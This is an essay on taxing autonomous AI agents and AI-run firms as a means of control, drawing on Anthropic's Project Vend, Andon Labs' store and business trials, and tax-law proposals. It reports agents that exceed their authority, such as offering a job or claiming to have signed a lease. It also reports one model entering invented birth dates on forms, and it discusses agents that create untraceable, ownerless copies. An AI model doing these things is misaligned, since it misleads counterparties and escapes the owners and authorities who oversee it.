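# Taxing autonomous AI agents and AI-run firms as a means of control

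## How earnings from AI are taxed, and what a tax can control

Legal scholars have proposed taxation as one way to keep autonomous AI under human control. The proposals cover AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and transactions with little human direction, and AI-run firms, where AI makes most of the operating decisions, whoever owns them. Such agents can already sell services, hold money and pay suppliers. Taxing them would raise some revenue, but a tax is relevant to control because it comes with registers, compulsory accounts and penalties. These might help people see what agents are doing and hold somebody responsible for it, though how much they would help is disputed.

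### Businesses that AI already runs

The best-documented early case is Project Vend, a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic made the experiment public in June 2025. It ran the shop with Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses to see what goes wrong. A Claude model named Claudius managed the shop and at first lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better records of item costs, and another agent as chief executive. The chief executive helped little, and it approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused. The business spread to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

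Humans still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and every purchase had to go through a person because Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface. They also caught the legal mistakes. Both agents were ready to lock in a price for a bulk lot of onions to be delivered in January, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned this kind of contract since 1958. Claudius also offered another employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

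Andon Labs went on to open a full retail store, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Luna hired two full-time workers, but their formal employer is Andon Labs (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also claimed to have signed the shop's lease, although the law required a human notary. When one worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Luna made most of the decisions, but people performed the acts with legal force, which is the fact that matters for tax.

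The latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, gave agents more freedom by having three leading models each devise and run five real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the terms as $1,000 of starting capital per business, a US bank account, a debit card and 77 hours of trading from November 30, 2026, with no human help, although one model requested it 21 times. The fifteen businesses made 12 sales worth $825.91 in total. Every business lost money, $2,742 in all, before counting the cost of running the models. One, a translation service called Translated by Tomorrow, made a single sale and lost $104. Three days is a short trial for any new business, so the losses are weak evidence about what an agent could earn in a year. The trial is better evidence that an agent with a bank account and a card can start trading almost at once.

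### Who owes the tax today

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, including humans and corporations. A taxpayer is the legal person who owes a tax and must file the return, the form that reports income and costs to the tax authority. AI agents are not currently legal persons, which *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists among the obstacles to applying law to them. As a result, an AI cannot own property, file a return or respond to enforcement, according to *Can we tax the robots?*, an opinion piece in TechRadar. The tax on an agent's earnings therefore falls on its principal, the human or company on whose behalf it acts, usually whoever deployed it.

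An agent's legal status does not depend on what its instructions call it. Simon Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces the first prompt given to Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, which opened "You are the owner of a vending machine," but Claudius legally owned nothing.

Take, as a running example, an online translation business run by an AI agent. The agent finds customers, quotes prices, translates documents and sends out the bills, and a company with a human founder owns the business. In a year it has revenue of $1,000,000 and costs of $900,000, which leaves a profit of $100,000. Corporate income tax is a tax on a company's profit, and the US federal rate is 21%, so the company owes

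0.21 × ($1,000,000 − $900,000) = $21,000.

The company reports this on its own return under its own taxpayer number, which lets a tax authority match returns, payments and bank records to one legal person. The agent has no taxpayer number, and if it appears in the company's accounts at all, it is as a software or computing cost. If the founder had traded in their own name instead of through a company, the same $100,000 would go on the founder's personal return and be taxed at personal rates.

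The tax base here, meaning what the state taxes, is profit. The choice of base matters for young AI-run firms. None of Andon Labs' fifteen businesses made a profit, so at the end of the trial a profit tax would have raised nothing from them.

This rule is simpler than the corresponding rule for harm. Kolt describes a startup whose founder hands market research, product design and investor pitches to a team of agents, and notes that it may be hard to hold the founder liable if an agent breaks the law unsupervised. Liability depends on who is responsible for an act, but income tax mostly depends on who receives the money. When a company's agent earns a fee, the company receives it, however little anyone there knew about the job.

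The rule works poorly in two cases. The first is a shell company, which holds one asset or activity and little else, often to limit its owner's liability. If the translation business mistranslates a contract and the customer sues, the customer can normally recover only from what the company itself owns. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, expects many technology companies to put autonomous AI into shells for this reason, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. A shell is still a legal person that must file a tax return, so the rule still applies, but the tax authority may be unable to collect if the shell has no assets when the tax is due. The second case is ownerless AI, where the rule has no one to apply to because nobody can trace the agent earning or spending money to a human or company.

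Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, may soon test companies managed by AI. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably could not start a limited liability company under present rules, because those rules assume a human at several steps (Government Technology). A draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" under an AI manager, for a trial period and under state supervision. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a recognizable legal identity would give courts and creditors a definite entity to pursue. The company could own property and sue and be sued in its own name.

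Even so, the company, not the agent, would be the legal person, and it would need exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary company. The draft classes the new company as a partnership for state tax. A partnership ordinarily pays no income tax, and its partners report the profit on their returns, so Delaware would tax the member on the translation business's $100,000. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of November 19, 2026.

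### What taxes are for

One worry about AI is that it could reduce tax revenue, much of which comes from labor. According to Transformer, direct taxes on labor made up 42% of UK government tax revenue in 2024/25, and taxes on workers make up around 84% of US federal revenue. The US figure is on the high side, since individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains. A human agency with the same accounts as the AI-run translation business might spend $600,000 of its $900,000 on translators' wages. US payroll taxes, at a combined 15.3% for employer and worker, would raise $91,800 on those wages, more than four times the $21,000 of corporate tax. The translators would owe income tax as well. The AI-run firm spends the $600,000 on computing instead. Its suppliers pay some tax on what they earn from it, but the state probably still loses much of the difference.

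Taxes also redistribute income from people who gain from a change to people who lose from it. A TechRadar article suggests a levy on commercial uses of AI that would go into a dividend fund and be paid directly to the public.

Taxes can also regulate. A regulatory tax, such as one on cigarettes, is meant chiefly to change conduct, with revenue secondary. Avi-Yonah told Michigan Law that the bulk of the US federal tax code regulates activities, and he wants to use that function on autonomous AI. Xavier Oberson, a tax professor at the University of Geneva and an early advocate of taxing robots, wants to tax AI mainly to replace the revenue lost when it displaces workers. The two aims can conflict. A cigarette tax that stopped all smoking would succeed completely as regulation but raise nothing. A finance ministry that depends on revenue from AI has a reason to want more AI, even if the tax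 was meant to limit it.

### Four ways a tax system can control

A tax can change prices. Economists usually have this route in mind, but it's easy to overrate because an ordinary profit tax does very little to steer conduct. A business with revenue *R*, costs *C* and a flat tax rate *t* keeps (1 − *t*)(*R* − *C*), so the choice that gives it the most profit before tax also gives it the most after tax. Suppose the translation agent could raise its company's annual profit from $100,000 to $110,000 by skipping a check that keeps clients' documents confidential. At a flat 21%, the company keeps $79,000 with the check and $86,900 without it, so it still gains by skipping the check. If the rate rose to 31% for firms that skip the check, the company would keep only 0.69 × $110,000 = $75,900 without it, which is less than the $79,000 it keeps with it. The rate has to depend on the conduct for this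 to work, so somebody has to observe whether firms do the check.

For a tax to influence a decision, whoever makes the decision also has to care about the money, as a founder presumably does. Anthropic suspected that training its AI shopkeepers to be helpful had led them to make decisions more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a trader. Such an agent might not respond much to a tax rate unless its principal changed its instructions.

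A tax can also make people register, because nobody can send a bill without a name and an address. The Delaware draft shows what registration could look like for an AI-run firm. The founding certificate must name the member, state that an AI agent manages the business and describe what the business does. The company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it. One such company may not be the member of another, which stops a founder from using a chain of them to hide who is ultimately behind the business. Whoever signs a filing does so under penalty of perjury. This penalty matters because a register that agents fill in by themselves could be full of false entries. In Andon Labs' trial, Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, according to Faisal.

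Reporting goes further than registration because it recurs. The translation company must state its revenue and costs every year, and the tax authority can check those figures against third-party reporting, which requires banks, platforms or customers to tell it what they paid someone. Some payers must also withhold tax, meaning they deduct it from the payment and send it to the state. Employers do this with wages, so Andon Labs must do it for Luna's two hires. All of these reports are about money, so a return listing $1,000,000 of revenue doesn't show whether the translations were accurate. The periodic reports in the Delaware draft would cover the test itself, and state officials could ask for any relevant record, but those duties come from the supervised trial, not from the tax.

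Finally, a tax authority can punish non-payment. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, every AI company owes an annual tax of $1,000, whether it is careful or reckless. That is only 1% of the translation business's profit, but the penalties for not paying are much heavier. The company loses its good standing and with it the right to sue in the state's courts. The Attorney General can ask a court, on five days' notice, to bar the company from all business until it pays. After three years without payment, the state must cancel its certificate. But the member does not become liable for the company's debts merely because the company failed to pay the tax, so a founder who is willing to lose the company can leave the tax unpaid.

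Five positions have formed on how to deal with AI that earns money. Their supporters disagree about whether anyone can identify an AI as a taxpayer, whether tax records would tell overseers anything useful, and whether the state could collect the tax. They also rely on different routes to control:

- Taxing the AI itself relies mainly on price, with a tax rate that rises with the harm an agent does. It needs registration too, since an agent without a legal identity cannot owe anything.
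- Taxing the people and companies behind the AI relies on registration, reporting and punishment. These taxpayers already have names, bank accounts and something to lose.
- Taxing automation in general relies on price. It could take the form of a robot tax, on owning or using machines or software that replace workers, or a token tax, on the units of text or data that an AI model processes or produces. Either one makes AI work dearer across the board and does little to single out a harmful agent.
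- Taxing the capital that AI systems accumulate, such as computing hardware, relies on price to slow the accumulation and on reporting to show who holds what. Anthropic has raised this possibility for an economy in which AI systems themselves consume much of what it produces, as Transformer notes.
- Relying on liability and direct regulation leaves all four tax routes aside as instruments of control. Courts put a price on harm through damages, regulators keep their own registers and impose their own penalties, and taxes go back to raising money.

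## Taxing the AI as a separate legal person

The translation company owes the $21,000 and its agent owes nothing, because only the company is a legal person. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes taxing the agent itself, at a rate that rises with the harm it does. The tax is meant to change conduct and to supplement other rules on AI.

### Which AI would owe the tax

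The proposal covers only autonomous AI, and its definition starts from one by the tax scholar Lucas de Lima Carvalho. In *Spiritus Ex Machina* (2019), Carvalho set three conditions: the system can perform tasks that people associate with human intelligence and tasks beyond it, no human controls it directly or indirectly, and it has full managerial power over its own actions and resources. Humans may contain such a system without controlling it. For Carvalho, a person controls an AI if they profit from it, own its assets and intellectual property, and can stop it.

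The translation agent fails Carvalho's test because the founder's company profits from it, owns everything it uses and can switch it off. ChatGPT also fails because OpenAI owns it, so Avi-Yonah and colleagues drop the ownership requirement. They call an AI autonomous if it learns from its own experience, so that neither its programmers nor its owner can dictate, replicate or predict what it will do. Ownership doesn't matter under this definition, so the translation agent probably qualifies.

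This seemingly technical adjustment changes what personhood is for. Carvalho was worried about "disappearing income", which nobody owes tax on because the AI that earns it isn't a legal person. Ownerless AI is a similar case, in which a new taxpayer would fill a real gap. Carvalho would treat such an AI as an individual rather than a company. As he explains in Wolters Kluwer's *The International Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AAI)*, the law creates companies to separate assets from the humans who would otherwise own them, and no human would have a claim on this AI's assets. The AI could be the ultimate owner of companies, and clients would withhold tax from its fees as they would from a human contractor's. He accepts that it would also need the constitutional protections that human taxpayers have.

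The AI that Avi-Yonah and colleagues describe already has an owner who pays tax. Making the AI a legal person would add a second taxpayer, so doing this needs a justification other than missing revenue.

Their definition could also let owners escape the whole scheme. Most language models don't change their internal parameters as they work, although agents built on them may keep notes and records. An owner could argue that its model is fixed and so doesn't learn from experience, or that long testing has made it predictable. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor quoted by Transformer, thinks the shift from robots that follow instructions to agents that nobody fully controls could make it easier to define which automation to tax. Perhaps it could, but predictability is a matter of degree, and a tax authority would still have to decide whether each system qualifies.

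### From a liability rule to a tax rate

The scheme begins by making an owner strictly liable for whatever its autonomous AI does, so it would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show the owner was at fault. The owner could avoid this by putting the AI in its own shell company with no other assets. *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025), a published lecture, compares this to the way companies put asbestos into shells. Alternatively, tax law could require the shell.

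The law would then recognize the AI inside the shell as a legal person. Avi-Yonah and colleagues insist that the AI, not the company around it, would owe the tax. The shell would separate the AI's activities and revenue from the rest of the owner's business.

The harm index would be a score of how much harm an AI does. The owner would score its own AI, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would audit the result. The measures would depend on the kind of AI. For a chatbot, they might include the percentage of its answers that are hallucinations (confident inventions) or the amount of copyrighted work it uses. A higher score would mean a higher tax rate on the AI's income. A statistically valid measurement of harm would be enough, so nobody would need to win a lawsuit first. The tax would go to the countries where the AI's users are, since its servers can be anywhere.

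Avi-Yonah and colleagues also reject a tax on the data an AI uses, because they want a tax to be linked to conduct. A data tax would treat all data alike, even though more data can make a model hallucinate less. Ideally, the tax they want would raise no revenue, because the owner would have removed the harm.

The tax can work only if someone responds to its rate, and Avi-Yonah has given two accounts of who that is. In the lecture, he says it is humans, because an AI program, like a corporation, is not conscious in a way that would make it respond to incentives. He names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as the sort of person whose behavior the tax should change. In an interview with Michigan Law, he describes a different design, in which the AI has its own bank account and an instruction to maximize the money in it by all lawful means. The AI would then avoid harm to keep its tax down.

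That would work for agents like Anthropic's shopkeepers, which were too obliging to give money much weight, but only by making money the agent's goal. The index would discourage the harms it counts, but the instruction would give the agent a reason to do more of any lawful, profitable harm the index misses. The lecture's version is safer because a founder can have aims other than making money.

### Why a new person and a new tax

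Avi-Yonah and colleagues give four reasons for making autonomous AI a legal person:

- It can take part in a system of legal rights and obligations. They contrast it with trees and animals, whose interests may deserve more respect but which cannot perform legal duties.
- Personhood matches the tax, which treats each AI as a single entity responsible for its own bill.
- Existing tax law would apply to the new person by default. Legislators would not have to write rules piece by piece, which should reduce uncertainty and administrative cost.
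- Personhood may turn out to be useful in other areas of law, such as compensation for harm and intellectual property, as it did for companies. They take no position on whether AI should be a person in all of them.

The model throughout is the company, which acquired its legal powers gradually. At various points in the 1800s, American corporations could not commit crimes or own other corporations. Avi-Yonah goes back further, to the University of Bologna at the time of the Black Death, where the faculty was the corporation. The scholars wanted it to survive even if every member died, so jurists came to treat it as a person separate from its members. On this view, legal personality is a tool for human purposes, and giving it to an AI implies nothing about the AI's inner life or moral worth.

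There are three further reasons to leave the ordinary corporate tax alone. First, its rate serves many other aims, including raising revenue, while the new tax should ideally raise none. Second, AI produces only a small part of the income of companies like Apple, Google and Microsoft, so a higher rate on the whole company would mostly tax their other activities. Third, the old restrictions on the corporate tax, especially those in international tax law, need not apply to a new tax on a new kind of taxpayer.

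These are decent reasons for a separate tax but weaker reasons for a separate *person*, because the shell company can already be taxed separately. Once the translation agent sits in its own company, that company has its own accounts and files its own return. The legislature could apply the harm-adjusted rate to the company without deciding what an AI is. States already tax some kinds of company differently. The UK, for instance, adds a surcharge to the corporation tax that banks pay on their profits. Only the argument from international law may need the AI itself to be the taxpayer, and that argument is disputed. Avi-Yonah and colleagues themselves report the view of Christina Dimitropoulou, a tax scholar at Maastricht University, that a fictional AI person would only reproduce the treaty rules that get in the way now.

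### What the tax would reward

The article names no rates, but for illustration, the rate could be 10% plus 20 percentage points times a harm score *h* that runs from 0 to 1. An AI with a score of zero would pay 10%, and the most harmful would pay 30%. Only the part that depends on *h* is a regulatory tax. Avi-Yonah and colleagues would like the tax to raise nothing from a harmless AI, so the legislature would have to drop the 10% to achieve that.

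Suppose the translation agent handles 10,000 documents a year and makes a serious mistake in 600 of them, or 6%. Let the score be the error rate divided by 10%, with a maximum of 1, so that *h* is 0.6. Extra checking would bring the number of flawed documents down to 400 and the score to 0.4. On a profit of $100,000, the tax is

(0.10 + 0.20 × 0.6) × $100,000 = $22,000 without the extra checks, and

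(0.10 + 0.20 × 0.4) × $100,000 = $18,000 with them.

The business saves $4,000 before the cost of checking, which it can deduct from its profit. Without the checks it keeps $78,000. If the checks cost *c*, it keeps 0.82 × ($100,000 − *c*), which is more than $78,000 as long as *c* is below about $4,900. The owner therefore has a reason to spend up to about $4,900 on preventing 200 flawed translations.

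Whether that is the right amount depends on how much harm a flawed translation does, which the formula omits. If the mistakes are in restaurant menus and cost customers $5 each, the checks prevent $1,000 of harm, but the tax could lead the owner to spend nearly $5,000 on them. If the mistakes are in contracts and medical records and cost $5,000 each, the checks prevent $1 million of harm, but an owner who looks only at the tax would refuse to pay $5,000 for them. The tax saving is always 0.20 × the change in score × profit, so it grows with profit and not with harm.

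A firm with no profit saves no tax, so the score would have made no difference to any of the fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' trial. New AI-run firms are the most likely to make no profit, and they are also the firms whose conduct overseers know least about.

Economists would more often tax each unit of harm, which is called a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it. Here the business would pay for the estimated damage from each flawed document, whatever the business's profit.

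| Damage per flawed document | Profit | Harm prevented by the checks | Tax saved under the harm index | Tax saved under a charge per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $4,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $5,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The charge gives the right incentive in every row, but it is hard to set and can be impossible to collect in full. Somebody must put a dollar value on each kind of harm, which is hard for a mistranslation and harder for racial bias. At $5,000 per document, the translation company would owe $2 million even after the improvement. A business that does $2 million of damage to earn $100,000 should arguably close, but a state can't collect $2 million from a shell company that doesn't have it.

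Avi-Yonah and colleagues expect the harm-adjusted rate to work because the AI is fundamental to its owner's income. That is plausible for a very profitable AI. With a yearly profit of $1 billion, the same cut in the score would save $40 million, enough to pay for a great deal of checking. So the tax would most affect the large developers, whom Avi-Yonah discusses most, and would hardly affect a small or failing firm with a dangerous agent.

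Percentage scores also ignore how much a model is used. A model that gets 1% of a billion answers wrong makes far more errors than one that gets 10% of a thousand wrong, yet it is taxed at the lower rate. Multiplying the rate by profit corrects for this only to the extent that profit grows with use, which it often doesn't when the product is free.

### Whether anyone can score the harm

The harm index is modeled on ESG ratings, which grade a company's environmental, social and governance record, mainly for investors. Avi-Yonah concedes that ESG ratings can be criticized, but replies that people use them widely and are willing to invest based on them. The law review article makes the same defense.

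Wide use doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, and the agencies disagree with one another. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of the same companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More than half of the divergence came from agencies measuring the same thing in different ways. Differences in what they chose to measure mattered less, and differences in weighting mattered very little.

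That breakdown is awkward for the proposal, because an index for a single harm, such as mistranslation, would avoid some of the disagreements that come from combining carbon emissions with boardroom pay but would leave the largest source in place. The legislature could make scores consistent by prescribing one method for everybody, though they could then all be wrong in the same way. Taxpayers, unlike investors, can't ignore a rating they distrust. They have to pay the tax it implies or go to court. In the running example, a difference of 0.2 between two scorers changes the tax by $4,000.

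Some harms are easier to count than ESG performance. Hallucinations, for example, can be counted if someone has a reliable record of the truth to check them against. But Avi-Yonah proposes to count all hallucinations without distinguishing the defamatory ones. A chatbot that gets the publication dates of novels wrong could then score worse than one that occasionally accuses a real person of a crime. He also mentions medical malpractice and a foraging guide, written with AI and sold on Amazon, that could lead readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. Such harms are rare and severe, and an error percentage will mostly miss them.

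Self-scoring also gives the owner an incentive to cheat, and cheating could be easy. Suppose the translation company has to estimate its error rate from a random sample of 400 documents. If the true rate is 6%, about 95% of samples will show a rate between 3.7% and 8.3%, so chance alone can put the tax anywhere from $17,400 to $26,600. An owner who secretly draws five samples and reports the lowest error rate will, on average, report between 4.6% and 4.7%, saving about $2,700 in tax. An auditor who then drew one more sample of 400 could rarely prove that anything was wrong. Larger samples would help, but they cost more.

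An owner could also improve the test results without improving the work. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A translation agent could take special care over documents that looked like test material. Auditors can guard against this by sampling real past jobs, if the company has kept them and customer confidentiality allows it.

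Avi-Yonah and colleagues respond to the worry about self-scoring by pointing to IRS audits. Tax authorities can usually check self-reported figures against outside evidence, such as bank records or customers' invoices, but no comparable bank record exists for mistranslations. In the Michigan Law interview, Avi-Yonah drops self-scoring and gives the job to the government or an independent nonprofit. He says his greatest worry is who sets the scores, because if the IRS could set them, it would in effect be setting tax rates without Congress. He prefers an outside agency, which would remove the owner's simplest opportunity to cheat but would still depend on the owner for access to the agent and its work.

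### What the shell leaves for victims

The scheme's initial liability rule could harm the people it seems to favor. When a large company runs an AI itself and a court holds it liable, the victim can claim against all the company's assets. Once the AI is moved into a shell company, the victim can reach the owner's other assets only in cases of unusual misconduct, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

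Suppose a customer loses $2 million because the translation agent got a contract wrong. With a score of 0.4 and a profit of $100,000, the shell has $82,000 of that year's profit left after tax. That is about the most the customer can collect, and only if the owner hasn't already taken the money out. The other $18,000 went to the treasury, and the proposal doesn't direct any of it to victims.

Little changes for a founder with one small company, because the customer could never reach much more than that company's assets. The people who lose are those harmed by a rich owner's AI, since the owner's other assets would have covered their claims. Few owners would actually face strict liability, because the threat of it is meant to push them to put the AI into the shell, and Avi-Yonah and colleagues expect that to work nearly every time.

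Their partial answer is that lawsuits are too slow and expensive for most victims anyway, and they would rather prevent harm through the tax rate than compensate people afterward. But they also present the tax as a complement to compensation law, and a shell with no assets except the program undermines that law where damages are large. A legislature could fix this by requiring each shell to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital, though the article proposes neither.

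### An AI's ability to pay, and the cost of a new taxpayer

Xavier Oberson had the idea of an AI taxpayer earlier and for a different purpose. He suggested in *Taxing Robots?* (2017) that giving robots legal personality could create an "electronic ability to pay". Under the old tax principle of ability to pay, each person should contribute according to their means. A machine can have means only if the law lets it own property. Until then, the money it brings in adds to someone else's ability to pay. Oberson proposed in the OECD's *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps* (2017) that the law first attribute this ability to the robot's owner or the employer that uses it. The law could recognize it as the robot's own once the technology had developed further.

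Oberson later set out the sequence in *Taxing artificial intelligence*, written for CDBF, a banking and finance law center in Geneva. The state would first tax companies that use AI in place of humans. It would tax the AI itself only once tax law recognized AI units as taxpayers, much as legislatures made companies legal persons before taxing their profits. To qualify, an AI would need autonomy, its own assets, identification and human control. Requiring human control may seem at odds with requiring autonomy, and it separates Oberson from Carvalho, who wouldn't count an AI under human control as autonomous.

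The translation agent does its daily work autonomously and the founder can stop it, but it has no assets, because the bank account belongs to the company. Oberson would therefore tax the company for now. Avi-Yonah and colleagues would create a separate taxpayer by statute even before an AI has means of its own, and use the shell to mark off its income. Waiting suits Oberson's aim of replacing the tax revenue lost when jobs disappear, since a state can collect that revenue from employers in the meantime.

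Dimitropoulou's *Robot Taxation* (2024) examines whether a robot that works beyond human control could be a separate taxpayer, and ends by recommending a broader reform of business taxes. According to Avi-Yonah and colleagues, she objects that personhood merely for tax purposes would bring more administrative burden than benefit. This seems right for an ordinary profit tax. At 21%, the translation business's $100,000 profit yields $21,000 whether the state taxes the company or the agent, but taxing the agent also requires a new legal status and new filing rules.

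Dulevski and Ilieva (2025), in *Future Taxation of Robots*, write that the European Union would have to redefine legal personality, and that businesses would move to wherever the tax was lightest unless member states did this together. Legislators would also have to decide what counts as a robot's income, since it draws no salary. They found it hard to imagine robots issuing invoices and filing value-added tax declarations by themselves. That doubt is already outdated, because the agents in Andon Labs' trial set up businesses and took payments without help, but the legal obstacles are no smaller.

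The reply to Dimitropoulou is that she weighs personhood for only one purpose. Avi-Yonah and colleagues think the same status could also help courts with compensation and intellectual property, and that carrying over existing tax law would *lower* costs. They also count better conduct as a benefit, whereas an ordinary profit tax offers only revenue. Better conduct is the strongest point, because preventing $1 million of harm would justify a lot of paperwork. The article takes no position on whether other areas of law should adopt AI personhood, so the benefits there are speculative.

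A tax that depends on harm also costs more to run than the plain profit tax. If a human translator charges $30 to check a document, auditing a sample of 400 costs $12,000. At a score of 0.6, the regulatory part of the translation business's tax is also $12,000, so the audit would use up all of it. At 0.4, that part falls to $8,000, but the audit still costs $12,000. As the tax reduces harm, it raises less money for audits, so the state would have to keep funding them from other taxes to ensure the scores stay accurate.

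## Taxing the people and companies behind the AI

A simpler approach gives the AI no tax duties. A human or a company remains responsible for every return, payment and penalty, as in the translation business today. Nobody has to write filing rules for software or decide whether the agent learns from experience.

Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, gives a historical argument for this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, the law has recognized nonhuman persons, including Roman associations, Islamic endowments, Hindu idols and rivers. It has always dealt with them through human officeholders, whom it could find, question, prosecute and replace. Companies pay their taxes because directors and managers make sure they do. If an AI became a legal person with no such people behind it, someone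 could sue it, but the court would have nobody to answer the suit, no assets to collect and no way to stop the AI.

Keeping the duties on humans also stops them from shifting liability onto the agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn in AI Frontiers that people could evade liability this way if agents were legal persons. They also see an advantage in personhood, since customers might hesitate to deal with an agent they can't sue, but the translation business's customers can already sue the company. Courts also don't need to make agents legal persons to apply rules that depend on intention. According to *The Phantom Agent* (2026), an article from Stanford Law School, the law can treat an agent's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and still hold humans responsible.

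### What an untaxed competitor could charge

All this assumes that a person or company owns the AI. In *We’re putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) pointed out that agents can create other agents, so some AI income may have no human or corporate owner. If the state let these agents work tax-free, they would have an advantage over taxed labor. People would also have a reason to create ownerless AI, since they could program an agent to serve them, renounce ownership and use its services without paying tax.

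Suppose an ownerless agent opens a rival translation service with the same $900,000 of costs. The taxed company keeps $79,000 from revenue of $1,000,000. The rival keeps the same amount from revenue of only $979,000, because

$979,000 − $900,000 = $79,000,

and it pays no tax on the difference. It can therefore charge 2.1% less for the same work. The possible discount equals the tax rate times the profit margin, here 0.21 × 10%. At a margin of 40% it would be 8.4%, and a business that makes no profit would gain nothing from being ownerless.

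A 2.1% discount might win over customers who buy in bulk, but probably not a client who wants somebody to sue if a contract goes wrong. The advantage over human translators is much larger, but most of it is unrelated to ownership. Even an AI-run firm that pays everything it owes avoids the $91,800 in payroll taxes that a human agency would generate. Taxing ownerless AI like a company would therefore close only $21,000 of the gap, less than a fifth.

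Cowen also worried about services that nobody pays for. A founder could buy an agent, deduct the cost, disown it and let it run much of the business for free. This saves less tax than it seems to, because the business can't deduct services it gets for free. If it would otherwise have paid $100,000 for them, its taxable profit is $100,000 higher and it owes $21,000 more at a 21% rate. Free services to a household do escape tax, but so do the services of an AI that the household openly owns, just as nobody pays tax on cooking their own dinner. The government's main loss is the deduction for an agent that the founder has supposedly given up, and a legislature could disallow that deduction.

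Cowen added that the problem would grow as people got better at alignment, meaning making AI do what they want, since renouncing an agent is attractive only if it will keep obeying. He suggested taxing AI labor directly and having the AIs file returns.

### Finding an owner for every AI

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), law professor Frank Fagan tries to solve Cowen's problem with old rules of property law. He starts from the fact that a human wrote the first program in every chain of agents. If the law can assign each AI to a human or a company, it can also send them the tax bill.

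When an AI can be traced to its creator, Fagan applies accession, the rule that a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. A calf, for example, belongs to the owner of the cow. In his example, Parent, Inc. builds a tool to look for gaps between existing patents and instructs it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the tool sets up Orphan, Inc., which sells medical software based on discoveries that the tool did not report to Parent. (Fagan assumes here that a machine could form a lasting company without humans, which current law generally prevents.) Although Orphan did the work, it could not have done so without Parent's tool, so Parent owns Orphan and everything it earns. Fagan does not divide the earnings between them because that would weaken Parent's incentive to invest.

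If the translation agent set up a subtitling service on its own initiative and earned $40,000, accession would raise the company's profit to $140,000 and its tax to $29,400. The company would owe this tax even if it had never asked for a subtitling service.

Accession is less useful when the owner is known but out of reach. Cowen and Pearson (2026), in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, mention creators who die or live in countries like North Korea. Death isn't much of a problem if records survive, since the AI passes to the estate with the rest of the property. But knowing that an agent belongs to someone in North Korea does little to help a tax authority collect.

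An AI with no identifying information becomes untraceable if its creator loses it or if another AI created it. A creator may also design an AI to hide and to take payment through an anonymous cryptocurrency address. In these cases, Fagan looks at where the AI is running. If it is on a private server that outsiders can't use, it probably came from inside the firm, so it belongs to the server's owner by accession. For example, a firm would own an AI that a departed employee's program created on its machines.

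If the AI is in the cloud, on computers that a company such as Amazon rents to many customers, Fagan instead applies the rule of first possession, under which whoever first takes control of the AI owns it, as with a wild animal. He suggests decrypted access as the test of control because it is easy to verify. The first owner could sell the AI to someone better able to use it, and whoever owned it would owe the tax.

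Sometimes capturing an AI costs more than it is worth, and Fagan proposes that governments or charities then offer a bounty. Suppose the ownerless translator is worth $200,000 to a new owner but costs $250,000 to decrypt and capture. Nobody will try unless the bounty is more than $50,000. If the new owner then pays $21,000 a year in tax, the state recovers $50,000 in under two and a half years, provided the business lasts that long. For a malicious AI that nobody could lawfully profit from, the bounty would have to cover the full $250,000, and the state's return would be the harm prevented. Fagan admits that a race to capture an AI wastes the losers' efforts.

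Fagan also considers making the AI a legal person that pays its own tax, and concludes that this wouldn't solve untraceability. The AI could create untraceable agents, have them collect its fees and secretly take the money back, as a human owner could. This seems right. Fagan's own rules have a similar limit, since they produce no tax until somebody finds the AI, but they have the advantage of paying people to look for it.

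### Whether finders should be keepers

Fagan argues that first possession won't discourage invention, assuming that creators put the chance of accidentally losing an AI at or near zero. That is hard to believe of a company whose agents routinely copy themselves. If the company instead sees a 10% chance of losing an AI worth 100, the AI's expected value falls to 90, and the company won't spend 91 to build it. Still, a company can protect itself by keeping good records of what it made, so the effect on investment is probably modest.

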